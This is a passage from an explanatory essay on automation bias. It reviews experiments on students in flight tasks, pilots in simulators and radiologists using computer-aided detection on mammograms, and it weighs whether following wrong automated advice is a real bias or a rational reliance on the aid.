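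These figures also support a better version of the critics' complaint about planted errors. In the experiment, six of the 94 directives were wrong. If only one in a thousand were wrong, and people followed wrong directives as often as these students did, preventing each error would take 51 minutes of checking instead of 48 seconds. By planting many errors, the experimenters made checking far more worthwhile than it would be with a very reliable aid. A student who failed to check may have been following a habit that saves a lot of time elsewhere. Spending 51 minutes on glances spread over many flights may still be well worth it for a possible engine fire, but probably not for a radio call.

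Other results suggest that looking at the gauges and map took little effort in the experiment. The unaided students had to watch both constantly, yet their joystick performance did not differ significantly from the aided students'. They also found the task no more difficult and reported no more effort. If relying on the aid saved much attention, the aided students didn't use it to steer better or feel less busy. This evidence isn't conclusive, because there may still be a difference too small to reach significance, and because Skitka measured effort by asking how hard the students tried to improve and respond faster, not how often they looked at the gauges. Still, critics who defend not checking as a way to save effort need to explain where that effort went, because the results don't show it.

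In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka attributed the errors partly to people's liking for shortcuts. She and her colleagues also thought that people take less responsibility for a task they share with a computer, much as they clap less loudly in a group. The students' answers fit the second explanation rather better. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66). But a student who hands a job to a mostly accurate aid may reasonably say that it took some of the responsibility, so the answers don't show whether she handed over too much.

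Other studies provide better evidence that effort matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that most research links the bias to doing several tasks at once, but that it also occurs when people have only one task, possibly in part because the machine's output is hard to check. In the flight task, the students had to do several things at once, but checking a directive was easy because they only had to look at a gauge that was always right.

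Calling the commission errors a "bias" seems fair if the standard is good use of the aid, but not if the standard is working without it. The case is less clear for the omission errors, because avoiding them meant constantly watching the gauges, which was the job the aid was meant to take over.

### A second person and a warning

If checking took little effort, it should be possible to get people to check more. Skitka's second study tested three ways to encourage this: a second crew member, instructions about checking and a reminder on the screen. She recruited 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. They flew four flights, and the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. She doesn't report the total number of events, but at the pace of the first study there would have been about 50. The aid would then have erred on about 24% of events, which is above the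 break-even rate calculated from the first study.

Before the flights, the experimenters told one group of students that they could check the aid's directives, and another that they must. They told a third group about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on such aids. This group also learned what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them by watching the instruments without waiting for a prompt and by verifying every directive. For half the students in each group, the word "Verify" also appeared with each directive.

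On average, the students made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Neither a co-pilot nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference to either kind of error. But the co-pilot, who was supposed to help watch the instruments, also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A co-pilot whose sole job was to watch the instruments might have helped more.

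The training did make a difference to commission errors:

| What the experimenters told the students | Commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could verify directives | 3.84 |
| They must verify directives | 3.31 |
| How automation bias leads to errors, and to verify all directives | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better than the others, making about a third fewer commission errors than students with the ordinary instructions. If a short explanation was enough for this, the other students could probably have checked more too. This counts against the view that they had already found the best balance between accuracy and effort.

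However, Skitka counted only omission and commission errors in this study, so the extra checking may have made the students slower or less accurate on ordinary events without this showing in the results. Students who had just heard that people trust machines too much may also have begun to reject correct directives along with wrong ones, in which case the training would have made them more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. The trained students still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

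None of the three measures reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000). A directive gives the student a definite moment to check it, but when the aid misses an event its display doesn't change, so she has to remember to look without being prompted. If a lack of vigilance causes both kinds of error, as Skitka believes, it is surprising that the training reduced only one of them.

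## Pilots, a false fire warning and stated reliabilities

The students in the flight task had ten minutes' practice and risked nothing by pressing a wrong button. Professional pilots train for years, and a pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may crash. Two simulator studies that Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues ran in the 1990s suggest that pilots also follow wrong automated advice.

### The wrong engine

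In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared crews using a paper checklist with crews using one of two electronic ones in a simulation that required them to shut down an engine. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of the pilots with the electronic checklist did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, compared with 25% of those with the paper checklist.

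*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* gives these percentages without the number of crews behind them, which matters. Crews are the right unit to count because two pilots who agree on an engine make one decision. If the percentages are exact and the groups were equal, each group had four crews or a multiple of four. The table shows how often a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance if the type of checklist made no difference.

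| Crews in each group | Wrong engine, electronic checklist | Wrong engine, paper checklist | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 49% |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 13% |
| 12 | 9 | 3 | 4% |

With four or eight crews in each group, the result could easily be due to chance. With twelve, it would pass the usual 5% significance threshold, but the true difference could still be anywhere from about 10 to 70 percentage points. The study therefore supports the claim that some crews follow a wrong checklist when their instruments contradict it, but it is too small to give a good estimate of how many do.

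Even taken at face value, the percentages only describe a case in which the checklist was wrong. Whether crews are better off with paper also depends on how much a correct checklist helps. The paper crews went wrong 25% of the time, so on an equally confusing failure, correct advice could lower the error rate by at most 25 percentage points, while wrong advice raised it by 50. The electronic checklist would therefore break even with paper at an error share of at most 25 / (25 + 50), or 33%. If correct advice prevented only half of the paper crews' mistakes, the break-even share would be 20%. An electronic checklist that named the wrong engine one time in a hundred would be far below either figure, so crews would make fewer mistakes overall by following it than by using paper.

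Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who carried out the steps from memory with crews who worked from the checklist. They concluded that working from memory and relying on the checklist to learn the state of the aircraft both discourage crews from gathering information. But a crew working from memory isn't following a machine's advice, so some of what researchers attribute to automation may come from having a fixed routine.

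### Indicators that were not there

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a study of pilots who fly "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. One of these opportunities was an apparent engine fire, and pilots justified shutting down the engine by recalling several confirming indicators that had not been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory and reports that it also occurred in a later study.

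These false memories make it hard to find out what the pilots did. A pilot who never looked at the other indicators might later remember them as showing a fire, because a real fire would normally have set them off. A pilot who did look might have seen what she expected. A pilot's report that she checked is therefore weak evidence that she did.

Phantom memory is also a problem for the ecological defence, because people can only learn how reliable a cue is if they notice when it fails. A pilot who wrongly remembers the instruments agreeing with a false warning will count that warning as correct, and come to think the warnings more reliable than they are. The defence works best when people get accurate feedback, as a driver does when her app sends her into a traffic jam.

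Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied how far pilots had to answer for their performance, which made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier takes this as a sign that accountability encourages more analytical thinking. That seems too generous, given that imposing accountability had no clear effect. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, and the researchers decided only after the fact to compare pilots by how accountable they felt.

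*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a finding from the 1998 study that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. The finding fits two explanations equally well. Pilots may grow complacent with experience, or they may learn from thousands of uneventful hours that a silent system nearly always means a healthy aircraft, and so look less often.

### Choosing between a computer and a gauge

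A pilot who follows a false warning may not have looked at the other instruments, or may have looked and given them too little weight. To separate these explanations, Skitka ran three studies with written scenarios, asking whether automation bias is "in fact, a bias". She presented the computer's advice and the contradicting gauges side by side, stated how reliable each was, and looked at whether people still preferred the computer. Students also had to answer questions to show they understood which source recommended what.

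In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying an airliner with two engines. They hear a bang, the aircraft becomes hard to handle and they smell smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off. The gauges show engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. Each student then made 18 choices between the engines, for every combination of three reliabilities for the computer, the same three for the gauges, and an airport that was either near or far. The lower two reliabilities were 50% and 80%. (Skitka gives the highest as 90% in some places and 99% in others, which doesn't affect which source was better.)

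She scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Each source was the more reliable one equally often, so students who cared only about reliability should average about zero. She scored the other two scenarios, in a car and a nuclear power plant, the same way.

| Scenario | Students | Mean score | Choices that followed the computer | 95% range for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
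| Aircraft | 70 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 46–55% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 49.5% | 43–56% |
| Reactor | 61 | 0.04 | 52% | 44–60% |

The ranges, which follow from the spread of the students' scores, rule out a strong general preference for the computer but are consistent with a mild one, especially in the reactor study.

The students' choices changed with the stated reliabilities, which is better evidence that they chose well than an average of zero, because tossing a coin would also produce that average. In the aircraft scenario, the great majority followed the more reliable source, whether it was the computer or the gauges and however far away the airport was. When the two were equally reliable, students leaned slightly towards the computer, but not significantly.

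Individual students did differ, with average scores clustering around −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka interprets this as some people systematically preferring gauges and others preferring computers. These preferences may have been harmless, because a student could get either score without losing accuracy. In 6 of the 18 choices, the sources were equally reliable, so either choice was equally good. In the other 12, a student who always followed the better source would choose the computer six times and the gauges six times, which cancel out. If she also chose the computer in every tie, her average would be 6/18, or 0.33. Choosing the gauges in every tie would give −0.33. Other patterns of choices could produce the same scores, however.

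### When one source recommends doing nothing

In the aircraft scenario, both sources indicated that an engine should be shut down. In the flight task, the aid always told students to act, while the instruments often indicated that they should do nothing. Skitka therefore wondered whether people had followed the aid because they prefer acting to doing nothing, rather than because the advice came from a computer.

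To test this, she had 69 other students imagine driving home late in the evening. For half of them, the car's computer warned that the engine was overheating and told them to stop, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer reported no problem. In a safe neighbourhood, students tended to follow whichever source implied stopping, sometimes even when the other source was more reliable. They showed no general preference for stopping in a dangerous neighbourhood.

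Another 61 students faced a similar conflict in the reactor scenario, where the decision was whether to order an emergency shutdown. When the computer indicated a shutdown, the mean score was 0.36, so students followed the computer in 68% of choices. When the gauges indicated one, the mean was −0.38, so students followed the gauges in 69% of choices. Students therefore shut the reactor down about equally often whichever source indicated it. The overall mean was only 0.04 because these two preferences cancel out. The preference for shutting down was stronger when a mistaken decision to keep running could release radioactivity.

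Skitka calls this an action bias and describes acting on the less reliable source as less rational from the point of view of reliability. But reliability is only part of the decision. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand, and the two err independently, the odds that the core is overheating are

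(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.44, or a probability of 31%

Shutting down is then the better choice if failing to stop an overheating reactor is more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown. In the scenario, a shutdown leaves thousands of people without electricity for hours, but a release of radioactivity is surely more than 2.25 times worse. If the chance of overheating was only 1% beforehand, it would have to be about 220 times worse, which is less obviously true. Skitka didn't tell the students how common overheating was, so nobody can say whether they acted too readily. They did respond to the stakes in the right direction, stopping the car less when stopping was dangerous and shutting down the reactor more when running it was dangerous, which looks more like weighing consequences than like a bias.

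The preference for acting may explain some of the commission errors in the flight task, where a needless button press did little harm. It can't explain following a directive to press the wrong button when the gauges indicated a different one, or shutting down the wrong one of two engines.

### Failing to look, or looking and not seeing

From the three scenarios, Skitka infers that people who make commission errors generally don't look at the other information. She argues that if they were discounting it, they should still have preferred the computer when she showed them both sources. She concludes that automated information "does not literally bias how people process other information". She thereby concedes a good deal to the critics, because her conclusion means people weigh the evidence sensibly once they have it.

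The inference is less secure than the scenario results. People might discount their gauges only when they are using a joystick, working to a deadline, and have seen the computer be right many times in a row. None of this is true of a student reading a scenario. The scenarios also state the reliability of both sources, which may remove the reason people discount one of them. Someone who vaguely believes that computers are more reliable can't easily act on that belief after reading that this computer is right half the time.

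Skitka's own group has reported some evidence of discounting. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes earlier work in which people's belief in the superior judgment of computers strongly predicted whether they followed advice that contradicted other information. That information was easy to get, so a failure to search is not an obvious explanation. In later work, the researchers found only a weak link between such beliefs and commission errors.

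A better method is to record what people look at, as Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) did in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer could log every check. The first experiment had 56 engineering students, some of whom had an automated aid that offered a diagnosis when something broke. The aided students checked a little over 90% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses.

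Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time, and 18 students followed it. Seven of them had not checked everything they needed to. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to discover the mistake. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students looked at the readings without taking them in, rather than noticing the conflict and discounting it. Their evidence is that students who caught the mistake spent much longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual, as if they had noticed no conflict.

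They regarded this evidence as inconclusive and ran a second experiment with 88 students. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what she had checked and what the readings had shown. A student who could report the contradiction but had still followed the aid must have discounted it. Manzey and colleagues conclude that commission errors can come from incomplete checking, inattentive checking or discounting. Skitka was right that people often fail to look, since in two earlier studies by Manzey's group, most of those who followed wrong advice had not checked it properly. But she had considered only two of the three explanations.

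This also limits what we can infer from the pilots' actions. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* says the crews in the engine study disregarded contradictory indicators, which sounds like what the paper calls strong automation bias. But a crew that never looked at the indicators, or looked without taking them in, would have shut down the same engine.

### Does not looking excuse the user?

If Skitka is right about most commission errors, users judge the evidence soundly, and any fault lies in their decision to stop searching. This partly helps the critics, because they can defend that decision as a way to save effort.

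Whether this defence works depends on the decision, as it did in the flight task. Suppose, for illustration, that comparing a fire warning with the engine gauges takes ten seconds, and that only one warning in a thousand names the wrong engine. Crews would then spend a total of under three hours on checks for every wrong shutdown they prevented. That is very little time to spend to keep a working engine, unless a ten-second delay makes a real fire much worse. A general habit of trusting the automation may be sound, but it doesn't justify skipping the check before shutting down an engine.

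Some evidence suggests that people cut back on checks in a sensible way. In the first life-support experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening most of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues describe this as an optimisation. But with the most automated aid, students also skipped essential checks when the fault was complex and checking meant intervening in the system. They cut back where checking was hardest, and there is no reason to think the aid was most reliable there.

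The defence that relying on automation saves effort hardly applies to inattentive checking, because the students who opened every reading without taking it in had already spent most of the effort that checking takes and gained nothing from it. It would be odd to call this a decision rule, and "lapse of attention" describes it better than "heuristic" or "bias".

### Why Mosier thinks the cockpit needs another kind of judgment

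Mosier makes her own ecological argument against trusting the best cue. She distinguishes two goals of judgment, correspondence and coherence. Correspondence is accuracy about the world, which people traditionally achieve by combining several fallible cues. Coherence is consistency among the pieces of information a person has. Early airmail pilots relied on correspondence. They often navigated by following railway tracks, and their planes had one landing light tilted down so they could see the tracks at night.

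Modern pilots read most of what they need from screens. Mosier puts the match between what the instruments display and the world at close to 100%, but only as long as the relevant indicators are consistent with one another. She concludes that pilots now have to achieve accuracy mainly by checking the indicators for coherence, which takes deliberate analysis. Quickly recognizing a familiar pattern, which served pilots well when they looked out of the window, is not enough.

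Her main example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believe the pilots wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The control unit was set to "−33", which means that angle in the mode they apparently intended. In the active mode, it meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain. The two settings look very similar. A pilot who relied on the number alone would be using a cue that had probably worked on every earlier approach, but its meaning depended on the mode.

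Cue validity can hide such cases because it is an average. Suppose 990 of 1,000 warnings are correct, giving the warning a validity of 99%. The gauges contradict all ten false warnings and, because of faults in the gauges, ten correct ones. The warning is then always right when the gauges agree with it, but right only half the time when they disagree. A pilot who knows only the 99% figure will see no need to check the gauges, although a glance at them would tell her which of these two probabilities applies.

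Critics of the term "automation bias" can accept this argument without giving up their principles. They hold that a rule is good or bad relative to an environment, and Mosier claims, using Brunswik's vocabulary, that the environment has changed. But they can't defend reliance on a single display merely by citing its reliability, because the rare cases in which the displays conflict are the ones that matter.

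Consistent readings can still be wrong, as when displays share a faulty sensor. Mosier gives the example of a perfectly coherent landing on a runway where a truck has stalled, and notes that smoke or an odd sound can be vital for diagnosing a technical fault. In a 2007 study, she and her colleagues found that pilots who met conflicting information took longer and checked more, which suggests that they did not simply discount it. Under time pressure, however, they searched less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate.

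Mosier thinks the most important open question may be how pilots can do enough analysis without becoming overloaded. They may not need to analyse everything. A rule such as "compare a fire warning with that engine's gauges before shutting it down" uses very little of the panel, so it is still a heuristic, and it would have exposed the false advice in the engine scenario. But it only works if the pilot can find the relevant readings. Mosier complains that designers often hide the underlying data behind simple pictures or leave them out. When designers do this, it makes little sense to blame the pilot for not checking the data.

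## Radiologists and computer prompts on mammograms

A radiologist who reads a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breasts) has the underlying data in front of her, but they are much harder to interpret than a pilot's gauges. She has to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection is software that marks areas of the image where it finds signs of a possible abnormality. The marks, or prompts, mean only that an area deserves a look. The reader, as researchers call anyone who examines the films, still judges what the area shows and decides on recall. (Newer AI systems that also rate the mammogram come up in the next section.)

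Readers are supposed to examine the films as usual before looking at the prompts, which are there in case they have overlooked something. According to the label of ImageChecker, the system used in the main studies below, they should also not drop a suspicion because the software failed to mark it. If readers always followed both instructions, the software could add recalls but never cause a missed cancer.

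### Fifty readers with and without prompts

Paul Taylor and colleagues tested ImageChecker in a British trial with 30 radiologists and 20 less qualified readers. Each reader saw the same 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. The software had marked the cancer in 45 of them and missed it in 15 (25%). It had also put false marks on the films of about four in five healthy women. The prompts had no significant effect on how many cancers readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled.

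Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, split the results by whether the software was right. An error in the table is either a missed cancer or an unnecessary recall.

| Cases | Errors without prompts | Errors with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marked | 314 (14.0%) | 279 (12.4%) |
| Cancers the software missed | 427 (57.1%) | 445 (59.4%) |
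| Healthy women, false marks | 936 (18.9%) | 987 (20.0%) |
| Healthy women, no marks | 163 (15.5%) | 102 (9.7%) |

(One of their tables swaps the two conditions for the cancers, but their text and error rates show which is which.)

With prompts, readers missed 35 fewer of the cancers that the software marked and 18 more of those it didn't mark, so total misses fell from 741 to 724. The formula from the flight task puts the break-even error share at 40%, well above the software's 25%. The 40% figure is very rough, because neither change is significant by itself. An earlier evaluation found the software missed only about 10% of cancers. At that rate, readers would find about one more cancer in every hundred with prompts than without.

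The 445 misses also show why omission errors need an unaided baseline. Counting every cancer that both the software and the reader missed would give 445 omission errors, but the same readers missed 427 of these cancers without any software, so the lack of a prompt added only 18 on balance. Most cancers that are hard for software to detect are also hard for people, which also limits how much the prompts can help.

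If the readers had recalled every marked cancer and otherwise decided as before, they would have missed 427 cancers instead of 741. They achieved only a small part of this improvement. But this standard is less reasonable than perfect checking was in the flight task, because the readers were not told which marks were right. Recalling every woman with a mark would have meant recalling most of the healthy women.

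### Twenty cancers the software missed

The trial included too few of the software's misses to study them closely, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty of the women had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of these cancers. It had put marks only in the wrong place in 11 of the missed cases and no marks in the other nine. The researchers selected real errors instead of planting false ones, but the share of cancers missed, 67%, was still unusually high.

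Twenty readers from the original trial, 12 of them radiologists, read the new set with prompts and found only 52% of the cancers. To see whether the software or the difficulty of the cases caused the low rate, the researchers had 19 other readers, six of them radiologists, read the same films without prompts. Six experienced members of this second group then reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was. Based largely on their answers, the researchers excluded six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram.

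| Remaining cancers | Number | Found with prompts | Found without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Not marked | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| All | 24 | 61% | 73% |

The differences on the cancers that the software missed are statistically significant, but they may not all be due to the prompts. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with prompts also found fewer of the cancers that the software marked correctly, although those marks should have helped them. They recalled slightly fewer healthy women too (10%, against 14%). Neither of these two differences is significant, but both suggest that this group may have been less inclined to recall anyone.

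If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers reflects such a difference between the groups, the prompts explain only about 3 points of the gap on wrongly marked cancers and 12 on unmarked ones. In the original trial, where the same people read with and without prompts, the software's misses lowered detection by only about two points. But at most six cancers in that trial had no marks at all, so it could easily have missed an effect of the absence of marks. A later experiment by Taplin and colleagues (2006), in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without prompts, supports the general pattern. As Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe in *Computer Aided Detection*, prompts made the radiologists better at finding visible cancers that the software marked and worse at finding those it did not.

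The critics' measurement claim clearly applies to the overall drop from 73% to 61%, because that drop depends on a set in which the software missed most of the cancers. The claim applies less to the results for unmarked cancers. The readers knew the software from the trial, and the researchers did not tell them it would do worse this time. Only ten returned the questionnaire, but four thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its prompts more useful than before. Readers who don't notice a change probably keep the habits they formed when the software performed better. Their response to an unmarked cancer may therefore be a fair guide to what happens when a normally reliable aid misses one.

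Half the women in the set had cancer, far more than in normal screening. This can't explain the difference between the groups, because they saw the same films, but it makes the percentages a poor guide to clinical practice. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study in which mammographers' accuracy in tests correlated only weakly with their accuracy at work.

Data from clinics don't settle whether relying on the prompts is a good policy. Fenton and colleagues (2007) reviewed over 200,000 patients at 43 centres and found that the software led to more recalls and biopsies with hardly any improvement in cancer detection. According to Alberdi and colleagues, several other studies found that radiologists detected significantly more cancers with the software. Defenders of reliance therefore can't assume that radiologists do better with it than without it.

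### Readers who gain and readers who lose

The small average effect in the British trial may hide larger effects on particular readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the trial to look for them in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013). They measured each reader's ability as the share of cancers the reader recalled without prompts minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled, and the difficulty of each cancer by how many readers missed it without prompts. They then used a statistical model to estimate how the effect of prompts varied with both.

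With computer prompts, the 44 less able readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% range: 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most able readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7). The gain is small but applies to many more decisions, so it adds up to about 32 extra detections across all the readers, compared with about 13 lost.

This result seems plausible, because someone who would have missed a difficult cancer anyway does no worse when the software misses it too. Alberdi and colleagues mention a similar finding that when spelling and grammar checkers failed to flag an error, this did more harm to people with better verbal skills.

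However, the reanalysis was exploratory, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between the groups after seeing where the effects changed. Luck alone would also produce effects in the same direction as both findings. Readers who score best in one session have usually been somewhat lucky, so they tend to do worse in another session with or without prompts, while those who score badly tend to improve.

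Povyakalo and colleagues discount this explanation because a reader's ability score was not significantly related to the share of cancers she found without prompts. That is only partly reassuring, since the relationship came close to significance. The most able readers found 40% of the difficult cancers without prompts and about 26% with them, while the other readers found 29% without prompts. Luck could explain a fall to around 29%, and the remaining three points represent only about three decisions. A new trial that measured ability beforehand would be needed to show that prompts harm the best readers.

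### Two rational ways to miss a cancer

Even if prompts cause some readers to miss cancers, it doesn't follow that these readers rely on them too much. In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" may misrepresent why such errors occur. They describe two forms of "normative reliance", meaning reliance that fits a rational way of making decisions. Both can cause a reader to miss a cancer that the software misses, even if she misses fewer cancers in total.

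In the first form, readers learn that a film without marks rarely shows cancer, and so they search it less. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 women have cancer. The software marks 90 of the cancers, marks only the wrong place in five and leaves five films unmarked. It also puts false marks on 80% of the healthy women's films. (These numbers are for illustration, but the rate of false marks is close to the one in the trial.)

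| Films | Women | Women with cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With marks | 8,015 | 95 | 1.2% |
| Without marks | 1,985 | 5 | 0.25% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

A mark hardly changes the probability of cancer, but the absence of marks reduces it to a quarter of the average. A reader with limited time therefore has good reason to spend less of it on unmarked films. Suppose that without the software she would find 75 of 100 cancers, including three of the five on films the software leaves unmarked. With the software, she searches those films less and finds only one of the five, but the prompts and the time she saves help her find 78 of the other 95 instead of 72. Her misses fall from 25 to 21, although she misses two cancers she would have found unaided.

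The second form of normative reliance arises because a screening programme can only handle so many recalls. Prompts lead readers to recall more women, both with and without cancer. To keep the number acceptable, readers require stronger signs than they otherwise would before recalling a woman for something the software has not marked.

Suppose a reader without the software recalls 500 women, 75 of whom have cancer. The prompts lead her to recall another 60, including eight whose cancers she had overlooked. The clinic has room for only 500, so she stops recalling the 60 women with the faintest unmarked signs. Three of these women have cancer. She now finds 80 cancers and misses 20 instead of 25, but those three women would have been better off without the software.

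These readers use the software sensibly, but the size of the adjustment matters. The second reader would do worse than before if the 60 women she no longer recalls included nine with cancer. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that readers may overcompensate. Readers also have difficulty learning the right adjustment, because a reader who misses a cancer doesn't usually find out at the time. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi and colleagues point out that experience mainly teaches readers to recognise the software's failures in cases they can read well themselves, where they least need its help. This weakens the ecological defence of readers' reliance on the software, as phantom memory did for pilots.

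The trial gives some support to the idea that readers take the absence of a mark as evidence that a film is normal. Among healthy women whose films the software had not marked, readers recalled 9.7% with prompts and 15.5% without. This was the only significant change among the four groups of cases. Researchers who watched readers also saw them use the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall. But these findings don't show that readers searched less, and Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had found no evidence of reduced attention in the trial or the follow-up studies. Some readers may have noticed a suspicious area, seen that the software had not marked it, and decided that it was harmless.

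That breaks the rule on the label, so it counts as over-reliance by the manufacturer's standard. But the rule itself is questionable if the goal is accuracy, because it tells readers to ignore useful information. Alberdi and colleagues say it may be "normatively incorrect", and doubt that people could follow it even if they tried. They suggest giving readers a simple procedure for weighing the absence of marks roughly correctly.

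### Mistrust and the word "complacency"

Alberdi and colleagues also report that the harmful effects occurred even though readers said they mistrusted the software. If so, excessive trust can't be the whole explanation. But their source for this is the 2004 experiment, which reports no measure of trust, so it can't show whether the readers who distrusted the software were the ones who made more errors with it.

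Readers can mistrust the software's marks and still rely on the absence of marks. The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking no action when there is no warning. Readers complained to observers about the many false marks, and their low opinion of the marks was justified. But software that marks too much gives readers a better reason to take an unmarked film as normal. A questionnaire that covered only trust in the software would miss this difference.

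Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long argued about the related word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection (2000) that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Alberdi and colleagues report that Moray argued again in 2003 that the fault often lies in the machine. They also report Wickens and Dixon's view that operators choose to depend on an aid they know is imperfect because they need their attention for other tasks, especially when they are busy.

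Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more generally in 2004 that terms such as "complacency" are folk models, which put a familiar label on an error without explaining it. An investigator may infer that an operator was complacent because she missed a signal, and then cite complacency as the reason she missed it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending three other concepts that such critics had attacked: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these separately from performance and use them to predict it.

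The reply shows how to avoid the circular argument, but it doesn't justify calling a reader complacent whenever she misses an unmarked cancer. That would require recording how long she looked at unmarked films and showing that a longer look would have been worth the time, and the mammography studies do neither. Wickens and Dixon's explanation would similarly need evidence that readers use the attention they save for something useful, such as examining the marked areas.

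The remedy depends on the explanation. If readers are complacent, training them to be more careful may help. Making them record a decision before they see the prompts may not, because a reader who knows that prompts are coming may already have become less cautious. She can record "no recall" for a doubtful case and wait to see whether the software marks it. She follows the label's rule, since she never changes a decision because a mark is absent, but whether she recalls the woman now depends on the software. Alberdi and colleagues warn that the extra step could make things worse by adding to the time pressure.

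Radiologists can also make errors by disregarding the software. They try to explain why the software made each mark, which takes time and attention. When one correct mark appears among several obviously false ones, a radiologist may dismiss them all and overlook a cancer that the software found. Telling radiologists to rely on the software less would make this error more likely.

### Moving risk from one patient to another

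Alberdi and colleagues warn that a computer aid may lower the risk of a missed cancer for the average patient but raise it for the average patient of a certain age or ethnic group. They present this only as a possibility. The trial does suggest a shift between types of cancer, since readers missed fewer of those the software marked and more of those it didn't.

As in the flight task, the balance also depends on how serious the errors are. If each of the 18 extra misses in the trial did more than about twice as much harm as each of the 35 that the prompts prevented, the software would do more harm than good, though nobody has shown that it does. Even if the software does more good than harm overall, it helps some women and harms others, so a rule that is sound for the reader may still be unfair to some of her patients.

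Alberdi and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by designing software to find the cancers that people tend to miss, even if its overall detection rate does not improve. The software would then add more to what readers can see for themselves, and it could leave out many marks on things they would have noticed anyway. Alberdi and colleagues also suggest occasionally slipping made-up cases with wrong prompts into readers' normal work to remind them how the software fails. Readers would then adapt to the planted errors as part of their environment, and if these were too frequent, readers would learn to ignore software that is better than it seems.

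## Trials that plant wrong AI advice in medical cases

The software in the mammogram trials only marked places to look at. Newer AI systems suggest a rating or a diagnosis, so a doctor can go wrong by agreeing with them. To find out how often this happens, researchers have planted wrong advice in 30% to 50% of the cases they show doctors.

### Ten right ratings, then twelve wrong ones

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. As Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI-assisted diagnosis, the radiologists believed a newly developed AI product had made the suggestions, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were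 wrong.

The table's group sizes and experience levels come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

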